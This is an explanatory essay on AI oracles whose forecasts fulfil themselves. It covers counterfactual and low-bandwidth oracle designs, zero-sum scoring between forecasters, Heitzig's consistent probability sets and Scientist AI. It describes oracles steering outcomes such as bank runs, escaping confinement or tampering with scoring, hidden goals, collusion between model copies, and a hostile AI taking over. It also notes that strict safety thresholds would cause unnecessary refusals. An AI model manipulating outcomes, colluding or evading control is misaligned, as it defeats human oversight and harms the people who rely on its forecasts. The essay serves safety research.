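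Abram Demski's story about a prediction machine called Predict-O-Matic raises a further problem for machines that keep learning while in use. Training changes such a machine when its forecasts are wrong, so it gradually stops making forecasts that cause their own failure but keeps making those that bring themselves about. If someone often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer, their behaviour becomes slightly more regular. The machine then learns the new pattern and keeps the forecasts that work best as suggestions. Over time, the person and the machine could settle into a routine that nobody planned.

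Consistent forecasts may tend to be ones that people like. If an oracle forecasts that someone will take a certain step and regret it, that person probably won't take it, and the forecast will be wrong. Hudson and Treutlein think this makes very bad consistent forecasts less likely, but they point out that this effect doesn't help when each person gains by acting on bad news. A depositor who hears that a bank run is coming gains by withdrawing money before others do, even though all the depositors would be better off if nobody did.

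### Who has to believe the oracle

An oracle can't influence people who ignore it. If only one driver in ten believes the jam forecast, the slope of the reaction function goes from −0.5 to −0.05, and the limit on the oracle's dishonesty falls from 25 percentage points to 2.5. Similarly, a warning about a bank may not start a run if only one depositor in ten believes it.

Alexander doubts that AI forecasts will change public debate much, because people already repeat false claims that an AI system would correct in a moment. Alexander's own response to two AI forecasts supports this view. The systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI at 1 and 2.2 per cent. Alexander, who belongs to a movement that is spending heavily to bring about such a treaty, did not give up hope, reasoning that the question was probably unlike those on which the systems had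 proved their skill.

But for many questions, only a few people need to believe a forecast to make it come true. If a company is told that a project will fail and cancels it as a result, the company has made the forecast come true by itself. The same can happen to a couple who ask whether their marriage will last. If the treaty campaign's funders had believed the two forecasts and stopped paying for it, the treaty would have become even less likely, and the low figures would have looked well founded.

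People may also come to trust an oracle for reasons that have little to do with its influence. Alexander suggests that they may accept a figure such as 11 per cent more readily from a machine than from a human expert, and that a well-known AI brand could earn a reputation anyone can cite. An oracle could build that reputation by predicting elections and economic statistics, where its answers changed almost nothing. People might then rely on the same record when they ask about a bank run, although it contains no evidence of how the oracle chooses an answer when that answer determines the outcome.

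## An oracle that forecasts a world in which nobody reads its answer

An oracle rewarded for accuracy can increase its reward by steering people, because the reward depends on what happens after they read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring the oracle only when nobody has read its answer, so that its reward can't depend on how people respond. They called the design a counterfactual oracle because it forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, although people usually do read it.

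### Scoring only the hidden answers

Someone asks a question, and the oracle stores its answer where nobody can see it. A random device, which the oracle can neither predict nor influence, then determines whether people get to read the answer. Usually they do, and the oracle gets no reward, however accurate the answer is. Occasionally the system hides the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rorke call an erasure. People carry on without it, and an automatic system later compares it with the outcome and rewards the oracle accordingly. Each question is a separate episode with its own reward, so the oracle should have no later reward to work towards.

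The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the outcome and S is a proper scoring rule. I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, so it removes every reward that could depend on readers' reactions. After an erasure, the chances of each outcome are the same whatever the answer was. The oracle therefore does best by honestly forecasting what happens after an erasure.

Suppose an oracle judges 1,000 similar banks, and the system hides 1 per cent of its answers. As before, the chance of a run is 0.2 if the oracle announces a figure below 0.5, and 0.98 otherwise. Suppose it is also 0.2 if depositors hear nothing. If the oracle gives the same answer about every bank, these are the total squared errors to expect:

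| Announced chance of a run | 990 answers that people read | 10 hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 158.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.98 | 19.4 | 7.7 |

An oracle scored on the 990 public answers would announce 0.98 and cause nearly all of those banks to fail. If it is scored on the ten hidden answers instead, its best answer is 0.2. Changing the probability of hiding an answer would not change the best answer, because it multiplies every expected reward by the same factor.

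### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, earns its reward after people have read its answer, but it must choose that answer from a short list. It can still influence people, though it can't write a message that persuades them to release it from their control.

In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to the two designs, Armstrong gives the example of choosing among a million AI safety projects. The low-bandwidth oracle names a team to fund, and the funder picks another at random. The oracle is rewarded if the funder judges after a year that the named team did better. Choosing one name out of a million conveys about 20 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), roughly as much as four or five random letters.

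Users could get longer answers by splitting a question between oracles, but Armstrong and O'Rorke warn that this can defeat the purpose of keeping answers short. If two oracles each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer, each could deliver half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend choosing questions that people can break into parts, so that they can check the answer to each part before asking for the next.

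Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent harm if one of them is harmful. The bank oracle prefers the run even when its only options are 0.2 and 0.98. A commenter on Armstrong's post describes a more extreme case, in which one option would stop a hostile AI and another would let it take over and give the oracle the maximum reward, so the oracle would recommend the second.

### Four designs on one task

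Armstrong later compared four designs in a simulation. In each round, the oracle publishes a number x from −5 to 5 and then observes a random outcome, whose average is

- 2x + 2 if x is at most −1
- x + 1 if x is between −1 and 1
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is at least 1

The forecasts −2 and 4 are both consistent on average. Outcomes do not vary when x is at most −2.5. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1 when x is between −2.5 and 1, and equals x when x is above 1. Armstrong also added a trap around 2.5, where the forecast is always exactly right because the oracle has tricked someone or tampered with the system.

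The first oracle ignores its own effect and publishes the average of all past outcomes. Two others account for their effect by trying every permitted answer for 1,000 rounds and then keeping the one with the lowest average error. The low-bandwidth version chooses from the 11 whole numbers, and the high-bandwidth version from 101 numbers spaced 0.1 apart. In a tenth of rounds, the system erases the counterfactual oracle's answer and publishes 0 instead. In the other rounds, this oracle publishes the average of past outcomes that followed an erasure.

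| Design | Final answer | Average outcome when published | Average squared error when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its effect (69.3% of runs) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Ignores its effect (30.7% of runs) | −5 | −8 | 9 |
| Low-bandwidth (50.3% of runs) | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Low-bandwidth (49.7% of runs) | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The oracle that ignored its own effect on the outcome had the largest errors, and its errors were larger after it settled than while it was learning. It usually settled on 4, which is stable under repeated updating but produces widely scattered outcomes. In the other runs it drifted down to the lowest permitted number and stayed there.

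The high-bandwidth oracle found the trap at 2.5. The low-bandwidth oracle missed it only because its answers had to be whole numbers, and would have found it if Armstrong had put it at 2. Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers is therefore safe only if every answer on the list is safe. The counterfactual oracle had no reason to choose 2.5, because an erasure replaces that answer with 0 and the trick fails.

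After an erasure, the average outcome is 1, so the counterfactual oracle's answer of 1 is correct for the rounds that are scored. But when the system publishes that answer, the formulas give an average outcome of 2. Armstrong cautions that the answer estimates what would have happened after an erasure, and that readers should not treat it as a forecast of the actual outcome.

### The bridge forecast

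For the bridge, r(x) = 0.9 − 0.5x, and 900 of the 1,000 drivers cross it when they hear no forecast. The counterfactual oracle therefore answers 0.9. On the 1 per cent of mornings when the system hides this answer, 900 drivers come and the oracle gets a perfect score. On the other 99 per cent, the service publishes 0.9 and 450 drivers come.

More training would not correct this error, because the oracle learns only from mornings when its answer is hidden, and on those mornings the answer is already right. On this question, a low-bandwidth oracle would be more accurate, even though it has more freedom to steer the outcome. If it could choose among 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, it would settle on 0.6, which would be right when published.

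Heitzig objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. Anyone who asks this expects to read the answer, so the premise is false. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer describes a different world from the one in which they read it.

The oracle can also cause harm even when it has no incentive to. Suppose depositors are already nervous, and the chance of a run is 0.6 if they hear nothing. The oracle honestly answers 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5, and publishing that answer raises the chance of a run to 0.98.

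The bridge service could get a usable forecast by committing to publish a fixed figure whenever the oracle's answer is erased. Suppose it commits to 0.5. The oracle will then learn to answer 0.65, and the service can infer that the consistent forecast lies between 0.5 and 0.65. If the service later commits to 0.6, the oracle will answer 0.6, and the service can safely publish that. But the oracle needs enough mornings with erased answers to learn the effect of each figure. In the bank example, the oracle's answer would match the published figure at both 0.2 and 0.98, so people would have to choose between them.

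### Questions that suit the design

A forecast of a world in which nobody reads it does no harm if reading it wouldn't affect the outcome, as with most questions in forecasting tournaments. It can also serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of a published forecast, such as the one for the Tokyo Bay crossing.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. In the pandemic example, policy makers act only on a high forecast, so no published probability could be accurate. The counterfactual oracle can still give a definite answer, that many people will fall ill if policy makers hear nothing. When they read this, they impose distancing and prevent the outbreak. But if the answer has a 1 per cent chance of being hidden, one outbreak in 100 will, on average, come without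 a warning.

The design also suits tasks whose value doesn't depend on a prediction coming true. One entry in Armstrong's contest asked the oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI safety forum. After an erasure, people write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the oracle's text resembles the most popular ones. When people read the oracle's text, they get the ideas early and may never write those posts themselves, but the ideas are just as useful. Armstrong thought the best entries for the counterfactual oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work.

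People still have to do the work whenever the system erases the oracle's answer. To use the counterfactual oracle for the funding decision, Armstrong proposes committing to fund two random teams for a year after an erasure and compare them. The oracle names the team it predicts will beat others most consistently. Its answers can be scored only if people actually make this comparison after some erasures.

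### Learning from a few hidden answers

A service that makes one forecast a day and hides 1 per cent of them gets three or four scored answers a year. Suppose the chance of a jam without a forecast is 0.9. To estimate that chance with a typical error of three percentage points, the oracle needs about 100 hidden forecasts, which would take 27 years. Hiding a tenth of the forecasts would cut this to under three years, but drivers would have no forecast one morning in ten.

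The discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* describes how an oracle that receives zero reward for every answer people read may treat these zeros as evidence about the quality of its answers. If the score is the negative squared error, for example, zero is the best possible reward, so a poor answer that people read looks perfect. The simplest remedy is to train only on questions whose answers nobody read.

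Another suggestion in the discussion is to train the oracle beforehand and use the hidden answers to keep it up to date. Records from before a forecasting service began, like those Docomo used, are a natural source of training data. But they go out of date, so some later answers still have to stay hidden.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that erasing an answer amounts to selecting its question for training. Paul Christiano describes a similar idea in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where developers label a random sample of the cases a system handles in use and train it on those. Because the system answers before anyone draws the sample, it can't behave well only on the sampled cases.

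This protects against frequent errors better than against rare ones. Suppose an oracle gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 questions. There is a 99 per cent chance that people will read that answer, and if they do, training will do nothing to prevent the next one.

### Other oracles and missing answers

The design assumes that people see no forecast when the oracle hides its answer, but they may consult another oracle. Suppose two navigation apps each serve half the drivers and hide their forecasts on different mornings. When one app hides its forecast, the other app's users still react to the forecast they see. Each app therefore learns to answer about 0.72 instead of 0.9, and when both publish, 540 drivers take the bridge. With ten apps, the answers would be about 0.62 and the outcome about 0.59.

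Learning from one another makes the oracles' forecasts more accurate in the bridge example, but in the bank example it can make them self-fulfilling again. If ten oracles all announce a 0.98 chance of a run, depositors will panic even if one of the answers is hidden. The hidden oracle's best answer is then also 0.98, so all ten forecasts stay there. To prevent this, the companies running the oracles would all have to hide their answers at the same time, which would be hard to get competitors to do.

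For a similar reason, Armstrong and O'Rorke's rules forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. On the bridge, the second oracle would answer 0.9, and 450 drivers would come. The first oracle would therefore learn to answer about 0.45, and if that were published, about 675 drivers would come. Adding more oracles to the chain would repeat the cycle of publishing each outcome as the next forecast.

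A missing forecast can also affect people. Heitzig's mathematical model treats a refusal to answer as something people react to, like any other answer. Drivers who are used to a daily forecast may suspect a serious problem on a morning without one. If only 700 of them then take the bridge, the oracle will learn to answer 0.7, and publishing that forecast will bring 550 drivers to the bridge. Publishing a standard figure after an erasure would avoid raising suspicion, but the oracle would then forecast drivers' reaction to that figure.

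### What a capable oracle might work out

An oracle might work out that self-fulfilling answers exist even if training never rewarded them. That knowledge alone gives it no reason to use them, because they don't improve its score after an erasure. The danger is that training may have given it some other goal.

Wei Dai at first thought cheating would be impossible if only a simple, secure program saw the answer before scoring. Alex Turner objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which a capable oracle might tamper with. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of training by small corrections, would not favour tampering. He saw the problem as one of inner alignment, meaning whether the trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it for.

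Wei Dai then noticed that an honest scoring program isn't enough, because an oracle that tries to minimise the gap between its answer and the outcome could escape its confinement and change the outcome to match its answer. Developers would need an oracle that treats the outcome as beyond its influence even when it isn't, which Wei Dai thought was a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

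Another risk comes from the world that the oracle forecasts. One contest entry proposed that, after an erasure, people should wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves, which the oracle would try to predict. The entry's author later pointed out that if a hostile AI took control during that week, it could write the message itself. An honest oracle would predict that message and deliver it to people in a world where the takeover had not happened.

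If people used oracles continually, such messages could start years in the future and pass back one week at a time. The proposed remedy is to stop using one-week oracles for a week after any erasure and to compensate clients through a kind of insurance. A message could then still travel back one week, but no further. Wei Dai observed that the hostile AI would also have to give something up in its own world to gain power in one where the erasure never happened, and it might not do so.

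### Later versions

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested the counterfactual oracle on a real public forecast. Later proposals have mostly dropped real erasures. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so no user goes without an answer.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. To set the condition that nobody reads the answer, a user could ask how likely an event is if the system's answer is deleted immediately. If this premise contradicts what the system has learned, the system assigns the premise a probability of zero. The probability of the event given the premise is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. Any answer would fit, so a hidden goal could influence which one the system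 gives. As a safeguard, a second copy of the system estimates whether revealing the answer would cause harm, without changing the answer.

Without real erasures, people also lose a way to check the answers. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are correct for cases people can observe from those that are also correct for cases they can't. Erasing some answers at random lets people observe what happens when nobody reads the answer and compare that with the forecast. If the erasure is only imagined, they have to trust the system's model of what would have happened.

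*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead has the system predict what would follow from releasing a particular answer. For the bridge, it could predict that releasing 0.9 would bring 450 drivers and releasing 0.6 would bring 600. The system is never rewarded for the effects of its answers, and a separate program decides what to release.

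That program can also withhold an answer if the system predicts that releasing it would do much more harm than staying silent. People can't infer anything about an answer that was erased at random, but this kind of silence suggests that the answer was dangerous. Depositors who ask about their bank and get no reply may therefore withdraw their money.

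## Taking the choice of answer away from the oracle

In the bank-run example, a forecast of 0.2 comes true if an oracle announces it, and so does a forecast of 0.98. Accuracy can't determine which one the oracle announces, so something else must, and that also determines whether the bank fails. It might be a reward that favours certainty, or the point where training happened to start. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either prediction comes true.

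The counterfactual oracle avoids the choice by forecasting a world in which nobody reads its answer. Two other proposals are meant for oracles whose answers people read and react to. One has forecasters compete, so that none gains by steering events. The other has the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

### Rewarding forecasters for beating each other

Suppose two oracles forecast a bank run, a regulator publishes the average of their forecasts, and each oracle's reward is its rival's squared error minus its own. An oracle can win by causing a run, even though a more predictable world helps both. If one announces 0.2, its rival can announce 0.98, which makes the average 0.59, high enough to start a run. The rival's expected squared error is then 0.02, compared with 0.63 for the first oracle.

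In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) removes this opportunity by combining competition with conditional forecasts. The forecasters predict what would happen after each action a decision-maker might take. The decision-maker then acts, and only the forecasts for that action are scored.

A single forecaster could still manipulate the decision-maker. Suppose a funder can back project 1, which has a 50 per cent chance of success, or project 2, which has a 25 per cent chance (the numbers come from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, on which Hudson builds). The funder scores the forecaster by the logarithmic rule, under which a higher score is better. If the forecaster is honest, the funder backs project 1 and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster says that project 1 has only a 20 per cent chance, the funder backs project 2, which is easier to predict because it will probably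 fail. The expected score rises to −0.56, and nobody discovers the lie because project 1 never happens.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. Developers could use a rule that rewards good outcomes, but they would have to tell the system which outcomes are good.

Hudson's solution needs at least two forecasters. Each one's score is its own ordinary score minus the average score of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. The funder judges each project by the most favourable forecast it received. With two forecasters, A and B, the expected scores are:

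| Forecasts | Project backed | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A says project 1 has a 20% chance, B is honest | 1 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| A says project 2 has a 60% chance, B is honest | 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both say project 1 has a 20% chance | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A can still steer the funder to project 2 by exaggerating its prospects, but loses by doing so. Project 2 is also easier for B to predict, so that advantage cancels out and only A's error remains. If both forecasters understate project 1's prospects, either can gain 0.22 by telling the truth.

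Hudson proves that if all forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium they report honestly on the best option and the decision-maker takes it. Among rules that treat all forecasters and outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so Hudson thinks such incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident.

The forecasters have little reason to be accurate about options that the decision-maker rejects. The decision-maker can get honest forecasts for those too by sometimes picking at random among the acceptable options, without risking a disastrous one.

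The options also have to be specific. If a professor asks only which restaurant to go to, the forecast can still influence which dish the professor orders. Specific options make for a long list, but Hudson shows that the decision-maker can search it by repeatedly splitting it in two and choosing one half. A million options would take about 20 choices.

In the bank example, the regulator could treat "publish 0.2" and "publish 0.98" as two possible actions. Honest forecasters would predict a 0.2 chance of a run after the first and a 0.98 chance after the second, so the regulator would publish 0.2. Someone still has to choose between the consistent answers, but that is now the regulator rather than the oracle, and the regulator has to know which outcome is better.

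### Ignorant rivals, collusion and a small experiment

It is a strong assumption that all forecasters know the truth. Hudson proves that averaging works with two fully informed forecasters whose client has reasonably consistent preferences. Suppose instead that B knows nothing and gives both projects a 50 per cent chance, and the funder goes by the average of the two forecasts. A can then say that project 1 has a 20 per cent chance. The averages are 35 per cent for project 1 and 37.5 per cent for project 2, so the funder backs project 2 and A expects to beat B by 0.13. If A had been honest, its expected lead would have been zero. B's score is the same whichever project goes ahead, so it no longer cancels A's gain from an easier prediction.

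Using two copies of one model would give both forecasters the same knowledge, but it would also make collusion easier. If the copies always give identical forecasts, each scores zero whatever the forecast is, so the score gives them no incentive to be honest. If something other than the score leads both to favor project 2, they can both give falsely pessimistic forecasts for project 1 without lowering their scores, as long as neither deviates.

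Cooperation among forecasters can also help the decision-maker. When the decision-maker averages forecasts from three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to correct an error that the others share. If the forecasters can act in groups, all but one can correct the error together and gain at the expense of the one left out. Hudson proves that, with such cooperation, averaging also works for three or more forecasters.

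Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing a simulated decision-maker. Without competition, they became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, because they steered the choice towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When the networks competed for zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving.

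In a second test, Hudson started with a network that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different sets of forecasts from this network reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it did. The competing forecasts came from a single network, so neither test shows what happens when competing forecasters have very different information.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

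Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single probability. He starts from a reaction model f, which gives the chance of the event after each possible answer. For example, f({0.2}) is the chance of a run if the oracle announces 0.2, and f({0.2, 0.98}) is the chance if it announces both figures as possible. f(∅) is the chance if it gives no answer.

Requiring only that the outcome fall inside the announced set is too weak. Both {0.2} and {0.98} meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets it too, but announcing it would give people no information.

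Heitzig therefore also considers what happens if people narrow the answer down and act on only part of it. A set C is consistent in this stronger sense if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

where C′ stands for every smaller set that people could adopt, including the empty set and C itself. However people narrow the answer, the resulting chance is still in the set, and every figure in the set is the result of some way of narrowing it.

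The sets are ordered by inclusion, so {0.2} comes below {0.2, 0.98}, but neither {0.2} nor {0.98} comes below the other. Let F(C) be the collection of all reactions on the right-hand side of the formula. A larger set has all the subsets of a smaller one, so F(C) never shrinks as C grows. The Knaster–Tarski theorem then guarantees a smallest consistent set, which the oracle has to report. The theorem applies even if forecasts are self-defeating, because it requires F to be monotone, not people's reactions.

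To find the smallest set, the oracle starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the reactions to every subset it has so far. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.2 if depositors hear nothing. The first step gives {0.2}. Announcing 0.2 also leads to a chance of 0.2, so the set stops growing and the oracle reports 0.2 without ever considering 0.98.

For the nervous depositors in the previous section, the chance of a run is 0.6 if they hear nothing, so the first step gives {0.6}. Announcing 0.6 raises the chance to 0.98, so the set becomes {0.6, 0.98}. If announcing both figures frightens depositors as much as announcing either one, the set is complete, and the chance of a run rises to 0.98 when the oracle reports it. The procedure never reaches 0.2, a forecast that would have come true and probably saved the bank.

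Heitzig's rule would work the same way if "run" and "no run" swapped places. This neutrality is part of its appeal as a way to keep the oracle from pursuing goals. The drawback, as the nervous bank example shows, is that the rule isn't meant to find the better outcome.

Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule: the set must include the figure that would hold if the oracle said nothing, along with every consistent single forecast. For the calm depositors, the oracle would then report {0.2, 0.98} instead of 0.2. If depositors react to this set as they would to its midpoint, 0.59, they start a run. Whoever picks the rule therefore decides whether the bank survives, even though the oracle chooses nothing under either rule.

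The two rules also differ in Heitzig's example of a founder who asks whether a startup will succeed. The consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the chance of success without an answer is 0.4. The smallest set runs from 0.1 to about 0.26, with a few isolated values up to 0.4. It leaves out 0.9, although announcing 0.9 would make the chance 0.9. The even-handed set runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and a founder who hears that range has a chance of about 0.41.

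### From silence to equilibrium

Heitzig gets a simpler result by allowing only intervals as answers. It holds if the reaction to a single forecast is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and if the reaction to a range always lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the figures in it. The smallest consistent interval then runs from the chance without an announcement to an equilibrium. People would reach this equilibrium by asking for the chance if nothing is announced, then for the chance if that figure is announced, and so on until the answer stops changing.

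In the smoothed version of the bank run, where the chance rises steeply between forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, repeated asking moves a forecast that starts at 0.46 down to 0.2, and one that starts at 0.48 up to 0.98. The oracle therefore reports "0.2 to 0.46" if the chance without a forecast is 0.46, and "0.48 to 0.98" if it is 0.48.

After the first announcement, the chance of a run is at most about 0.43, and after the second it is at least 0.51. A two-percentage-point error in estimating what depositors would do without a forecast can therefore lead to a different announcement, and perhaps to a run.

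### Congestion forecasts and wide intervals

This result does not cover congestion, because drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast rises. A consistent interval still exists, but it extends past the equilibrium. On the bridge with the weaker reaction, 0.9 − 0.5x, repeatedly asking the oracle gives 0.9, then 0.45, then figures that alternate above and below the equilibrium of 0.6. Heitzig's separate result for straight-line reactions gives the smallest interval that contains all these figures. It applies here if drivers react to an interval as they would to its midpoint.

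| Example | Without a forecast | Consistent single forecasts | Smallest consistent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed bank run | 0.46 | 0.2, 0.469, 0.98 | 0.2 to 0.46 |
| Bridge, weaker reaction | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.9 |
| Bridge, stronger reaction | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 to 1 |
| Pandemic | 1 | None | 0 to 1 |

An announcement of "450 to 900 drivers" would be correct, since about 560 would then take the bridge, but it would give a driver little help in choosing between the bridge and the tunnel. With the stronger reaction, 1.5 − 1.5x, the announcement would be "anything from nobody to everybody". In both cases a forecast of 0.6 would be exactly right, and it is the only consistent forecast, so the oracle has no choice to take away. The rule can't return 0.6 alone because the set must always include the figure for when the oracle says nothing.

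The rule is more useful when no single forecast can be right. In the pandemic example, if answers don't have to be intervals, the smallest set contains only 0 and 1. If policy makers prepare for the worse figure by imposing distancing, few people fall ill and the answer is still correct. A conditional forecast is more informative because it gives the figure for each decision.

Heitzig suggests using the upper end of the interval in a similar way for AI safety checks. If the highest probability of harm is acceptable, the system can go ahead. Otherwise, it can stop or ask a person. This suits a decision-maker with a clear threshold, but a wide interval will cause many unnecessary refusals.

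### Where the reaction model comes from

Someone has to predict how people would react to every answer the procedure considers, including sets that nobody has announced before. A set of 20 figures has more than a million subsets. The interval result avoids most of this work because the oracle only needs reactions to single figures. In other cases, the oracle can round its answers outwards, for example to two decimal places, which guarantees that the search ends. Each step may still involve many subsets.

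Heitzig would train a neural network to predict the reactions and have a separate program search for the smallest set. Training would score the network only on accuracy and would not adjust it through the program's choice of answer. But people react only to the answer they receive, so each outcome can be used to check only one of the network's predictions. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the reactions to the other answers. Hudson's forecasters have the same weakness, because their predictions about actions that nobody takes can't be checked either.

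A network with a hidden goal would therefore still have a way to influence events. In the smoothed bank run, it could report that the chance of a run without a forecast was 0.48 when it was really 0.46. The program would then follow its rule and announce "0.48 to 0.98". If a run followed, the outcome would seem to confirm the announcement.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts in the Scientist AI programme

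Heitzig intends the rule as an addition to Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are developing at the nonprofit LawZero. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as separating understanding from preferences about how the world should turn out.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of self-fulfilling forecasts with a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make the prediction accurate. To avoid giving an AI system a similar incentive, LawZero wants to train it on a fixed dataset, without rewarding or penalizing it for the effects of its predictions.

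Bengio and colleagues also apply this restriction to choosing between versions of the system. Developers may not keep whichever version proves most accurate after release. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, this kind of selection produced forecasters that steered outcomes. Developers may still record the effects of the released system's predictions and include them in the data for a later system.

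One of their examples has a range of consistent answers. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance that it moves right equals the forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. An oracle could steer the marker towards a particular spot by forecasting 75 per cent whenever the marker was to the left of it and 25 per cent whenever it was to the right.

Bengio and colleagues want training to treat futures alike if nothing known beforehand distinguishes them. An oracle that fully respected the symmetry between left and right couldn't guide the marker from both sides to a spot on the right. It could still guide the marker to the centre, which treats both sides equally. The protection also depends on the world having such symmetries, and there is none between a bank run and a quiet month.

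The system must also treat the release of a forecast as an intervention. If an oracle usually forecasts a run only when a bank is in trouble, then such a forecast is evidence of trouble. To find the effect of releasing 0.98, the system has to ignore this evidence and predict what would happen if someone set the announcement to 0.98. It can then give a definite prediction for each possible announcement, so having several consistent answers is a problem only when something has to choose which one to release.

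In Scientist AI, a separate program called the Scaffold makes that choice. It looks for a figure that the system would still predict after taking the figure's release into account. If there are several, it has to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. If there is none, it can release the figure that comes closest, though in the pandemic example even that would be wrong by 50 percentage points.

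Heitzig's rule could replace the Scaffold's criteria for choosing between consistent answers. It leaves less room for judgement, but it produces a set, while the Scaffold releases a single output. The results also differ for the nervous bank. If the Scaffold counts a run as harm, it would choose 0.2 over 0.98, and the bank would probably survive. Heitzig's rule would give {0.6, 0.98}, and the bank would probably fail.

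To get the better result, the Scaffold's designers must specify in advance what counts as harm. That is easy enough for a bank run, but Bengio and colleagues call the general question very difficult and do not try to resolve it.
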